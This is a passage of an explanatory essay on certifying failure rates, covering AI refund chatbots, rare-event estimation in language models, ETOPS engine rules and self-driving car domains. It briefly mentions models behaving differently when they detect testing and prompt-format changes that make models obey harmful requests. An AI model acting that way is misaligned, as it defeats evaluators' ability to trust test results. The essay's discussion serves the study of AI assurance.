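Thousands of copies of an AI system can work at once, so running the tests takes less time than checking the answers. The automatic checker from the previous section catches 90% of serious errors and wrongly flags 1% of sound answers. With it, the assessor would need about 3.3 million tests instead of 3 million, to allow for the errors it misses, but the clerk would review only the 33,000 or so false alarms, which would take about 550 hours. A bound of one in a million is therefore practical for a refund product, provided the checker catches 90% of the serious errors that this product makes.

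Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, which they acknowledge is conservative. It is very inefficient for rare failures. Showing with 99% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about 4.6 billion failure-free tests with simple counting, but about 2.3 billion billion with Hoeffding's inequality if scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

The tests must be independent and the maker must report every attempt, but both conditions are easy to break. Three million rewordings of the same 1,000 questions are not independent tests. A product whose true failure rate is exactly at the bound has a 5% chance of passing, so a maker who runs the test 20 times and publishes only the best result has a 64% chance of getting a certificate.

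### The limits of testing

Engineers reached the limits of this approach long before modern AI. Aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli at NASA, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in London, argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that software meets such a target. Littlewood and Strigini added that if someone knows nothing else about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing, it has about a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing.

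Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) report in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that Western aviation authorities accept evidence that the developer followed strict design and checking procedures, instead of requiring statistical proof that software meets the one-in-a-billion figure. This undercuts Levy and Perl's main analogy, which treats the aviation figure as proof that regulators can verify such thresholds in complex systems. For software, regulators verify the development process, and Levy and Perl find that kind of evidence inadequate for AI. Bishop et al. also report that Britain's nuclear regulator does ask for statistical testing as well as evidence of good development, usually for systems whose targets are milder because several of them protect the same reactor.

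Self-driving cars have the same problem. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated, again by the rule of three, that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

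Other evidence can shorten the test. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million miles would be enough for an assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than the target. But someone has to justify that confidence, and the established ways of checking software don't justify it for a machine-learning system.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A tester needs fewer tests if they focus on inputs that are likely to cause failures, then weight the results by how common those inputs are in use. This is called importance sampling. Suppose one refund question in 100,000 mixes two currencies. A tester writes 1,000 such questions and finds serious errors in 50 of them, or 5%. These questions therefore add 5% of 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 2 million, to the product's failure rate. Random testing would need about 100 million questions to include 1,000 of this kind. The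 estimate leaves out any failure that the tester didn't think to look for.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up a benchmark for estimating how often a model will choose a particular rare token, or word fragment, next. They fed random strings of tokens to three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers. They first ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input to find the true probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Then they allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

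Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token, and they were more accurate than the other two, which extrapolated from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs. The simplest extrapolation fitted a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, much as RoMA does with confidence scores. It was barely more accurate than giving the same guess for every token. RoMA's extra check and transformation may help, but the result is a reason to distrust fitted curves at such low probabilities.

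*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and probability range and showed that the ranking of methods depends on which errors matter. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no example and gives an estimate of zero, which is dangerous in a safety test. Wu and Hilton's scoring formula can't handle zeros, so they adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a real assessor wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's formula can handle zeros, and the user can choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

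They also built an estimator that reaches a rare event in stages, so that a probability of one in 100 million could be estimated as eight steps, each with a probability of one in ten. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older extrapolation method did best because it tends to overestimate. A certifier would probably prefer that bias, but the method's estimate still isn't a certified bound, since nobody can state how confident to be that it is high enough.

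Real failures usually involve a whole response. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often such failures happen. A model writes many responses at once, pausing at intervals. At each pause, the method copies the responses that seem to be heading for a failure, drops some of the others, and weights the responses so that the final estimate is correct on average. The paper tests this on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. From one of the test prompts, the model produced a toxic story about 12 times in a million. With 14,336 samples per run, the best versions of the method gave estimates whose average over 40 runs was within 1% to 5% of that figure.

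The spread between runs was larger than the estimate itself, so a single run could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The reference figure came from 1,048,576 ordinary samples, which at that rate contain only about 13 toxic stories, so its standard error is about 28%. On Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model, the errors were 14% to 26%, but the harmful responses had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, which ordinary sampling can measure.

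The method has an advantage for certification because its samples remain usable if the authority later widens its definition of failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic, the errors of two other methods grew to about 60%, while the errors of three of the four versions of their method stayed within about 2%.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimated how often a small story-writing model produces text that is far too difficult for children. They estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than 4.2 million ordinary samples could show, though they expect their estimates for the rarest events to be right only to the nearest order of magnitude. Many of the "difficult" stories were nonsense that repeated one syllable dozens of times, which the readability formula scored as advanced prose, so an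 assessor who looked only at the probability would have misunderstood the failure.

None of these four studies measured a one-in-a-million failure in a model as large as those companies sell. Jones and colleagues came closer in 2025 by using a small set of test prompts to forecast rare failures of Anthropic's Claude models on a much larger set.

### Failures nobody has seen yet

Every method described so far requires testers to define failure before the test starts. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the chance that the next use will reveal a type of failure that testers haven't seen. The idea comes from estimates of undiscovered animal species. If 1,000 sessions with an AI agent produce 20 types of failure that each appear exactly once, the classic estimate is that the next session has a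 20 in 1,000, or 2%, chance of showing a new type.

Their version gives an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can keep testing until the bound is low enough without gaining anything by stopping at a lucky moment. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, after using a language model to sort the failures into 538 types. The 95% bound held from start to finish in 97.3% of 1,000 simulated test runs.

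It took about 3,000 sessions on average to bring the bound down to 10%, which means up to one session in ten could still show something new. When Li and colleagues let a cheaper judge label most sessions, the number that needed a reliable label fell to 896, but the total number of sessions rose to 8,943. The method also counts a trivial bug the same as a deleted database. Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can limit the expected harm if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

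### When the use changes

All these bounds hold only for the operational profile used in the test. Suppose 99% of the questions in the refund test are simple and 1% are disputes, and the cheaper product makes a serious error on 1 in 200,000 simple questions and 1 in 2,000 disputes. Its overall error rate is almost exactly 1 in 100,000, so it earns its certificate. If a buyer then uses it in a complaints department where 20% of questions are disputes, the rate rises to about 1 in 10,000, ten times what the certificate allows, even though the product hasn't changed.

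The best response is to certify each type of question separately and let buyers weight the bounds by their own mix of questions. Levy and Perl propose weighting gRoMA's categories in this way. Li and colleagues make a similar correction within the test itself, so that each new type of failure found in a dispute would count 20 times for this buyer. Both corrections require knowing the new mix, and neither helps with types of question that the test left out. A model can also behave differently in a test than in real use because it detects that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

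Another reply is to keep the system inside the profile the assessor tested. Levy and Perl propose a monitor that detects conditions outside the certificate, such as extreme weather, and makes the car fall back to a safe manoeuvre. The certificate then depends on the monitor, and Bishop and colleagues warn that nobody can estimate how well a monitor works independently of the particular vehicle it monitors. It is also much harder to detect that a chatbot has received an unusual question about a refund than to detect heavy rain.

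Attackers make failure rates harder to certify because they don't choose inputs at random. An input that normally appears once in a billion uses can appear thousands of times a day after someone posts it online. Levy and Perl cite a finding by Stanovsky and colleagues that small changes in the format of a prompt switch leading language models between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. If each format change had an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker who tried 50 would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

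Levy and Katz deliberately exclude attacks from RoMA, arguing that widely used systems, for example in aerospace, meet random disturbances more often than malicious ones. That is reasonable for faults such as a scratched lens, but not for a chatbot that can issue refunds. An assessor could report resistance to attack separately, for example as the hours a skilled team needs to obtain a false refund. A cap on refund size would limit the loss from each attack even when the certified rate no longer applied.

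An update also ends a certificate, because the new version may fail in new ways. Levy and Perl would require retesting with the same δ and ε after every material update, and they argue that automation makes this practical. To certify a failure rate below one in a million, a maker that updates its product every month would need 36 million failure-free tests a year, which would give it a strong reason to classify most of its updates as immaterial.

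### Doubt about the certificate

An assessor can put a number on the possibility that a certificate is wrong, whether because the profile changed or because someone made a mistake. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini consider a claimed failure rate that is correct with probability P. If the claim is wrong, the rate could be as high as some worse figure. The expected failure rate is then at most

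P × claimed rate + (1 − P) × worse rate

If an assessor is 99% confident that a system's failure rate is one in a billion, and the rate would be one in 1,000 if that claim is wrong, the overall probability of failure is about one in 100,000. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so proving an even lower rate with the same confidence would barely change the total.

The same calculation applies to the choice between the refund products. If the manager is 99% sure of each certificate and fears a rate of 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong, the expected rates are at most about 1 in 50,000 for the cheaper product and 1 in 91,000 for the more expensive one. These rates differ by less than a factor of two, although the certified rates differ by a factor of ten. The manager should pay for better evidence that the test matches the company's own customers before paying for a certificate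 with a rate ten times lower.

Doubt about a system's failure rate gradually falls as the system operates without accidents. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend releasing a new system on a small scale and expanding as evidence accumulates. They ask, for example, whether a fleet has a 90% chance of getting through the next year without an accident, which is easier to support than a claim that a car meets a tiny failure rate. Each accident-free period justifies a longer one, although a growing fleet reaches the mileage supported by the evidence sooner.

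Staged release suits refund errors because the company can correct the first few and learn from them. It is much less suitable for the failure Russell has in mind, since people might not be able to recover from losing control of AI even once.

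## Aircraft engine reliability stated as minutes from an airport

Since 1985, aviation regulators have turned engine failure rates into an operating limit. ETOPS (now short for "extended operations") is the set of rules under which an airliner with two engines may fly more than 60 minutes from an airport. An aircraft with 180-minute approval may fly any route that keeps it within 180 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at its speed on one engine in still air. An airline's route planner can draw a circle around each suitable airport and see which routes the circles cover, without knowing how often the engines shut down.

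The 60-minute limit dates from 1953. Piston engines then failed about once every 4,000 hours, according to DeSantis's history of the rules, *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (2013). Jet engines proved far more reliable, and in 1980 Boeing asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to relax the limit. The head of the FAA replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twin-engine planes fly long routes over water. He left in 1984, and in February 1985 TWA flew the first ETOPS passenger flight, from Boston to Paris, under a 75-minute limit. The FAA published a procedure for 120 minutes that June and one for 180 minutes in 1988.

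### The shutdown thresholds

The FAA approves a combination of one type of aircraft and one type of engine. Its measure is the number of in-flight shutdowns over the past twelve months, divided by the hours that all the engines ran in that time. Each month the newest figures replace those from a year earlier. The count covers every such aircraft in the world, including those that fly only short routes. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to its design rules, sets three thresholds:

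- For up to 120 minutes, at most 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or one in 20,000 hours.
- For up to 180 minutes, at most 0.02, or one in 50,000 hours.
- Beyond 180 minutes, at most 0.01, or one in 100,000 hours.

The world fleet normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service first, though the FAA can accept fewer. The manufacturer must also look for the cause of each shutdown and list the modifications, inspections and procedures that would prevent another. An airline that wants to fly ETOPS routes must carry out everything on the list. An aircraft with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can get 120-minute approval only if carrying out the list would bring its rate down to 0.02.

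These thresholds apply to a measured average, which is weaker evidence than a certified bound. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, a fleet has five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours. If it flew all those hours within one year, an aircraft type with a true rate of 0.03 would have about a 24% chance of five or fewer shutdowns. To certify 0.02 with 95% confidence on the same hours, the FAA could allow only one. The FAA partly compensates by continuing to count shutdowns. A hundred twins flying ten hours a day add 730,000 engine-hours a year, enough to detect an unreliable engine type soon.

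A small airline can't produce such steady figures. In its final rule, the FAA (2007) gives the example of ten aircraft whose engines run a total of 73,000 hours a year. One shutdown raises that airline's rate to 0.014 per 1,000 engine hours, above the strictest limit, for twelve months. The FAA therefore doesn't withdraw permission for a high rate alone. It looks for a common or systemic cause, and if it finds one, it can reduce the permitted minutes or revoke the permission.

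### An eight-hour flight

On an eight-hour flight, two engines run for a total of 16 engine-hours. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the chance that one shuts down is 16 × 0.00002, or 3.2 in 10,000. The other engine may then have to run alone for three hours, and the chance that it fails in that time is 3 × 0.00002, or 6 in 100,000. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 2 in 100 million that both engines fail. The table shows the same calculation for each threshold, using 240 minutes as an example of a permission beyond 180.

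| Permission | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | First shutdown | Second engine fails during the diversion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 8 in 10,000 | 10 in 100,000 | 8 in 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 3.2 in 10,000 | 6 in 100,000 | 1.9 in 100 million |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 4 in 100,000 | 0.6 in 100 million |

The longest permission has the lowest risk because its lower shutdown rate counts twice in the calculation and its extra minutes count only once. The figures are somewhat pessimistic about distance because they place every first shutdown at the point farthest from an airport.

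Airlines worldwide flew more than 1,000 ETOPS flights a day in 2004. At a double-failure rate of 1.9 in 100 million flights, a thousand flights a day would produce one double failure in about 140 years, so no regulator could measure the rate before approving an aircraft. Single-engine shutdowns are common enough to count. Even at 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, one occurs in about every 6,200 eight-hour flights, as Aviation Today's *Safety* (2003) calculates. Regulators therefore count single shutdowns and use them to calculate the double-failure rate.

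### Choosing how much risk to accept

The manager with the refund product had to pick a tolerance before turning a failure rate into a limit. European and American regulators have done this for aircraft engines in different ways.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, starts from the accident record. Modern jets had about 0.3 fatal accidents per million flying hours from all causes, and EASA allots a hundredth of that, 3 per billion hours, to losing both engines for unrelated reasons. For permissions beyond 180 minutes it tightens the target to 1 per billion. Its formula for the chance per flying hour is

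p = 2 × C × (T − t) × M × t / T

where T is the length of the flight in hours and t the length of the diversion. C is the shutdown rate in cruise, which engine makers' data put at about half the overall rate. M is the rate for an engine working at high power after the other has stopped, about twice the overall rate. In EASA's example, an aircraft with an overall rate of 0.01 loses an engine ten hours into a 20-hour flight and needs ten more hours to reach an airport. The result is 1 in a billion per hour, exactly the target. The eight-hour flight with a three-hour diversion at 0.02 comes to 1.5 in a billion, half of what EASA accepts for permissions up to 180 minutes.

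The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal behind its current rule, uses a relative index that doesn't give a probability:

index = L × D × E²

A route's risk score is its length multiplied by the average distance to a diversion airport and by the square of the engine shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours. A 5,500-mile route with an average diversion of 800 nautical miles and a shutdown rate of 0.02 scores 1,760. The FAA considered that level acceptable because extended-operations (ETOPS) flights had an excellent record. Because the rate is squared, halving it keeps the score the same even if the average diversion is four times as long. The FAA concluded that at a rate of 0.01, engine reliability no longer needed to limit how many minutes a flight could be from an airport, so it set a single shutdown-rate threshold for all approvals beyond 180 minutes.

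European regulators objected to this and wanted a curve on which the permitted rate falls gradually from 0.014 for a three-hour diversion to 0.01 for ten hours. The GCAA, the United Arab Emirates' aviation authority, also allows a continuous curve in its guidance, *CAAP 21* (2005). With a curve, every improvement in the rate adds a few permitted minutes, whereas under the American steps an engine at 0.021 qualifies for the same 120 minutes as one at 0.049. The FAA replied that with a single threshold it does not have to reassess the engines whenever a manufacturer asks for a longer diversion time.

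### Causes that stop both engines

All these calculations assume that one engine shutting down doesn't make the other more likely to shut down. But both engines rely on the same aircraft's fuel supply, and the same mechanics may service them. In 1983 both engines of an Air Canada 767 stopped in flight because an error in converting units had left it with half the fuel it needed. In 2001 a fuel leak stopped both engines of an Air Transat A330, which glided to the Azores. The FAA also lists a three-engine airliner that nearly lost every engine after mechanics fitted the same part wrongly on each, and a 747 that flew through volcanic ash. One failure can also cause another, when a worn engine has to work harder after the other stops.

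Suppose that one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. On the eight-hour flight, at 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, the chance of losing both engines to a shared cause is 3.2 in 10,000 × 1 in 1,000, or 3.2 in 10 million. That is about 17 times the chance of two unrelated failures. Defense Daily made the same assumption in a 2003 critique of ETOPS, but its figure was 100 times too high. Even if only one shutdown in 17,000 had a shared cause, the total risk of losing both engines would double.

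A limit in minutes does little to protect against a single cause that stops both engines, because an aircraft that loses both at once can only glide. The FAA calls such failures the biggest threat to long flights and addresses them through procedures and equipment. For example, the same person may not work on both engines during one maintenance visit, and newer designs must warn the crew of low fuel while the aircraft can still reach an airport.

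A company that uses one AI model to check another faces the same problem. If each model makes a serious error on one question in 1,000, both will be wrong about the same question once in a million only if their errors are independent, and two models trained on similar text may well misread the same question.

### Fire, electricity and the airline

Equipment other than the engines can also limit how many minutes from an airport an aircraft may fly. Cargo holds carry a gas that suppresses a fire for a limited time, and regulators reserve 15 minutes of that time in case the aircraft has to wait to land. If the gas lasts 195 minutes, the aircraft can't get permission for more than 180, however reliable its engines are. The FAA puts the rate of cargo and baggage fires at about one in 10 million flight hours, which is about 40 times the rate of unrelated double shutdowns in the 180-minute row of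 the table.

The FAA chief who opposed the change worried mainly about electricity. Each engine drives a generator, so losing an engine also reduces the electrical supply, and he doubted that one engine could power the controls, instruments and de-icing at once. He reportedly softened after Boeing offered extra power sources and better fire suppression. The FAA now requires three independent sources of electricity. EASA asks for a fourth beyond 180 minutes, unless the manufacturer shows that losing the other three is extremely improbable.

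Defense Daily argued that the rules still focused too much on engines. Only about a quarter of diversions result from engine trouble, and half have non-technical causes such as a sick passenger. A fire can destroy an aircraft within tens of minutes, long before it could reach an airport three hours away. The FAA declined to add smoke-detection standards to its 2007 rule, saying they were beyond the rule's scope.

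The airline also needs its own approval. An aircraft's flight manual must state that approval of the design "does not constitute operational approval to conduct ETOPS". Under the FAA's original procedure, an airline normally operated the aircraft for a year before it could fly 120-minute routes, and flew those for another year before it could apply for 180-minute routes. It also had to show that its maintenance, flight planning and crew training were good enough. In the first six months of ETOPS, maintenance problems caused oil shortages that led crews to shut down engines in three cases. In one of them, mechanics had failed to tighten a part on a gearbox. A perfect design wouldn't have prevented that mistake. Similarly, a certificate for the refund product wouldn't cover a company that connects it to the wrong customer records.

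### The Boeing 777

Boeing wanted the 777, a large twin-engine airliner that entered service in June 1995, to be allowed to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport from its first day in service. The existing procedure would have required years of flights first. The FAA agreed to a substitute that it called early ETOPS. Boeing had to show that it had removed the design flaws behind problems on its earlier aircraft, rigorously test the engines and the whole aircraft, and report and fix every significant fault.

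The aircraft test consisted of 1,000 flights. Shortly before the decision, the journalist Guy Norris reported that it had included deliberate engine shutdowns and a three-hour flight on one engine. The FAA granted 180 minutes to the version with Pratt & Whitney engines and to its first operator, United Airlines. Some pilots and passenger groups criticised how quickly the FAA approved it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing Gets Critical Boost For Its Two-Engine 777 Jet* (1995), though the International Airline Passengers Association said Boeing had met its concerns.

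The Joint Aviation Authorities, which then coordinated European regulators, at first allowed no more than 120 minutes. For the version with General Electric engines, they wanted 50,000 engine-hours of acceptable service before granting 180 minutes. European airlines had to keep to 120 minutes for a year, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful*. Identical aircraft could therefore have different limits, depending on which regulator oversaw the airline.

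The 1,000 flights were too few to establish the shutdown rate. If they averaged three hours, the two engines ran for a total of 6,000 engine-hours, and an engine ten times worse than the threshold would have had a 30% chance of completing them without a shutdown. Showing a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours with 95% confidence would require 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown. The FAA relied mainly on how Boeing had designed the aircraft and corrected its faults, much as regulators do with aviation software. The FAA (2003) later proposed replacing the fixed number of flights with a demonstration under ETOPS conditions.

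In 2003 the crew of a United 777 flying from Auckland to Los Angeles shut down an engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other before landing safely in Hawaii. EASA now also accepts early approval, but warns that it could revoke the permission immediately after one serious event.

Checking a new design against old problems helps less when the technology is new. Boeing had also designed the 787 for ETOPS from the start, but regulators grounded it in January 2013 after two serious failures of its lithium-ion batteries. DeSantis argues that new technology needs its own ETOPS-style scrutiny.

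The European approach was a form of staged release. This would probably take an AI company less time than it took aircraft makers, because a chatbot with a million daily users accumulates more uses in a day than a new airliner accumulates engine-hours in a year.

### Whether engines improved

The FAA says that ETOPS made engines more reliable. Before 1985 it considered 0.02 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours the best rate the industry could achieve, and by 2007 rates were at 0.01 or lower. The FAA credits design changes and aggressive maintenance that manufacturers introduced to keep the world fleet below the ETOPS limits. This is plausible because airlines had to make the repairs on the corrective-action lists after each shutdown to keep flying the routes.

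It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the rules. The FAA was judging its own programme and had no similar engines outside the programme for comparison. Jet engines were also improving long before 1985. In 1958 the FAA required an overhaul at least every 1,000 hours, and by 1968 the interval was 8,000 hours. Engines on three- and four-engine aircraft also improved during the ETOPS years. The FAA regards this as a benefit that spread from twin-engine aircraft, but it could equally be general progress.

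DeSantis concludes that no ETOPS flight has been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address. Ice in the fuel system caused a 777 to crash just short of the runway at Heathrow in 2008, but DeSantis excludes this accident on the grounds that landing is not part of the ETOPS portion of a flight.

There is little sign that the thresholds encouraged manufacturers to stop improving engines at a shutdown rate of 0.02, although they could have. From 1985 to 1988 the FAA had no numerical standard and required a fix for every problem it found. After it introduced the thresholds, airlines complained about continual compulsory upgrades, and in 1990 it stopped adding to the lists of required changes for aircraft that met the target, unless some other unsafe condition arose. Aviation Today still found in 2003 that many of the 92 ETOPS airlines were achieving 0.01, half the permitted rate. Airlines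 have other reasons to avoid shutdowns, including the cost of a diversion.

The shutdown rate can be gamed, because the FAA doesn't count events in which the crew throttles a faulty engine back to idle instead of shutting it down. In 2003, Defense Daily called this practice prevalent, without giving figures, and warned that a damaged engine left running might break apart. Idling can also be sensible, since the engine keeps supplying electricity and cabin pressure. The FAA requires manufacturers to report these events when they apply for approval, which makes the practice easier to detect.

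### Competing on minutes

Manufacturers had good reason to want a longer limit on flying time from an airport. TWA's 767 burned about 7,000 pounds less fuel per hour than the three-engine aircraft the airline usually flew from Boston to Paris, and a longer limit allowed straighter routes.

Manufacturers also advertised their ETOPS approvals. Boeing (1998) announced the 777-300's American approval on the day regulators certified the aircraft, and said it expected European approval for 180 minutes within the month. In *CFM56-7-Powered Boeing 737 Receives 180-Minute ETOPS Approval* (1999), GE Aerospace promoted the new 737 as the first single-aisle airliner in its class to be approved for 180 minutes.

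Companies also competed over the rules. McDonnell Douglas, which had no long-range twin to sell, warned in 1984 against relaxing the 60-minute limit too soon. Boeing later led a push for 240 minutes. Airbus, which was selling the four-engine A340 for long routes, opposed it, according to AVweb's *ETOPS Mania*. When the FAA allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific as an exception, Airbus argued that those flights should meet the stricter rate of 0.01. The FAA refused because it regarded them as 180-minute operations with an occasional extension.

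According to AeroXplorer's *How ETOPS Changed Long-Haul Flying Forever*, the Boeing 777 received permission in 2011 to fly up to 330 minutes from an airport, and the Airbus A350 received permission in 2014 for up to 370 minutes. Under the American rules, both twin-engine aircraft have to meet the same limit of 0.01 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, and beyond 180 minutes the permission depends on how long the fire suppression and other time-limited systems last. The A350's extra 40 minutes therefore don't mean that its engines fail less often.

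## Self-driving cars approved for stated roads, speeds and weather

A self-driving car's permission depends on its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds and weather that its maker designed it for. A limit of "motorways, up to 95 km/h" is as easy to read as an airliner's "180 minutes". The airliner's limit depends on a count of engine shutdowns, but regulators didn't calculate the car's limit from a failure rate.

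Engineers sort automated cars into levels. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4 the car needs no driver as long as it stays inside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in.

The manufacturer sets the boundaries of a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, requires a vehicle to recognise conditions including rain, snow, fog, time of day, light, lane markings, type of road and, where it matters, geographical area. The vehicle must also be able to anticipate leaving its ODD.

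### One domain in full

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first Level 3 system that American drivers could buy. The first five conditions in the table come from ArenaEV's *Mercedes-Benz pauses US L3 Drive Pilot to focus on new tech*, and the last three come from Mercedes's information for American customers.

| Element | Condition |
|---|---|
| Roads | Specific highways in California and Nevada |
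| Speed | Below 40 mph |
| Traffic | Heavy, with a car ahead to follow |
| Light | Daytime |
| Weather | Clear |
| Lane markings | Clearly visible |
| Roadworks | None |
| Driver | Visible to a camera above the instrument display |

All eight conditions must hold at once, so the domain is much narrower than any one of them would make it alone. Suppose a commuter spends 20% of their highway time in traffic that heavy, 80% of that time is in daylight, and 80% of the daylight portion is in clear weather. Drive Pilot would be available for about 13% of their highway time, even if every other condition always held.

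The domain can also change after the car is sold. In 2025 Mercedes's American arm released a software update that made Drive Pilot available in more situations, including certain construction zones (MBUSA, 2025).

### Handing back control

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, sets the main international rules for Level 3 cars. A car may use such a system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

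When the car is about to leave its operational design domain (the conditions it is approved to drive in), it must signal the driver to take over. If the boundary is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must signal early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. If the boundary is unexpected, such as sudden bad weather, it must signal as soon as it detects the problem. The warning must intensify within four seconds. If the driver hasn't responded after at least ten seconds, the car brakes to a standstill with its hazard lights on, though it can start this stop sooner after a severe failure.

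The car must also check that the driver can take over. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a head movement, in the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it starts the handover.

At 60 km/h, a car covers about 167 metres in ten seconds and another 35 while braking at the normal maximum for this manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, it covers about 361 metres and then another 163. At the higher speed, a car may therefore have to drive itself for about half a kilometre after detecting bad weather it wasn't designed for. A car may detect a weather limit only on reaching it, whereas a route planner can draw an airliner's limit on a map before take-off.

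### From 60 to 130 km/h

Regulation 157 originally capped the speed at 60 km/h. It dates from June 2020 and entered into force in January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). In September 2020, Germany presented a proposal to raise the cap to 130 km/h and allow lane changes. Eleven other delegations broadly supported the idea, according to *ALKS* (2020), a record from UNECE, the UN commission that oversees the vehicle rules.

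The members adopted the higher cap in June 2022. Driving Vision News reports that the amendment built on experience in various countries since 2020. That experience can't have included much driving by approved cars, because Mercedes got the first approval in December 2021 and began German sales in May 2022. The members couldn't have had a record comparable to the 250,000 engine-hours that the FAA normally requires.

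The amendment instead attached technical conditions to the higher speed. A manufacturer must base the top speed it declares on how far ahead the car's sensors can detect objects, and the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle. Braking at 5 m/s² takes about 28 metres from 60 km/h and about 130 metres from 130 km/h, excluding reaction time. Above 60 km/h, the car must also be able to change lanes during an emergency stop, so it can reach the hard shoulder instead of halting in fast traffic.

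Some of the requirements are exact enough to test. If another vehicle cuts in at a steady speed, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to impact is more than

relative speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

A vehicle that cuts in while travelling 36 km/h (10 metres per second) slower must therefore be more than about 1.2 seconds away, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

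The requirement to avoid pedestrians also weakens at higher speeds. Up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks across its path in plain view. Above that speed, it only has to use strategies that reduce the chance of a collision. Pedestrians are rare on motorways, but a reader who sees only "130 km/h" would not guess that the stricter requirement ends at 60 km/h.

The new cap therefore depends on what a car can detect and do, so a car with a better sensor is allowed a higher speed. The calculation doesn't include how often the sensor or the software fails.

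### What happened to Drive Pilot

Germany raised Drive Pilot's limit to 95 km/h, still well below the new cap. According to S&P Global (2026), a system of this kind cost €6,000 to €7,000, had limited uses and regularly switched itself off, which disappointed customers.

BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from this year's updated 7 Series. Its head of development said in March 2026 that demand for Level 3 was too low to make it profitable. S&P Global expected Mercedes to drop its own Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, from the updated S-Class and EQS this year. In the United States, Mercedes is replacing Drive Pilot in the S-Class with an advanced Level 2 system, which the driver has to supervise. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is also developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

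None of these accounts gives crashes as a reason. Drive Pilot was approved for too few conditions to be worth its price, whereas airlines saved fuel on every flight that a longer ETOPS limit made possible. An AI company could have the same problem as Drive Pilot if its product handled refunds only for simple orders during office hours, because customers might prefer an uncertified product that does more.

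### The 2026 regulations

In June 2026 UN members adopted two sets of rules for cars that do all the driving, including cars with no driver. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records one set under each of the two treaties on vehicle rules, and GlobalAutoRegs lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The Global Technical Regulation doesn't bind drivers or makers directly. Each country has to bring it into national law through its own process, as NHTSA, the American road safety agency, explained in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

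The rules have three main parts:

- A safety management system is the set of procedures by which a company finds and controls hazards, from the first design to the last car on the road. Auditors check it.
- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulations, test tracks and public roads.
- In-service monitoring means that the maker keeps collecting data after the sale and reports safety problems to the authorities.

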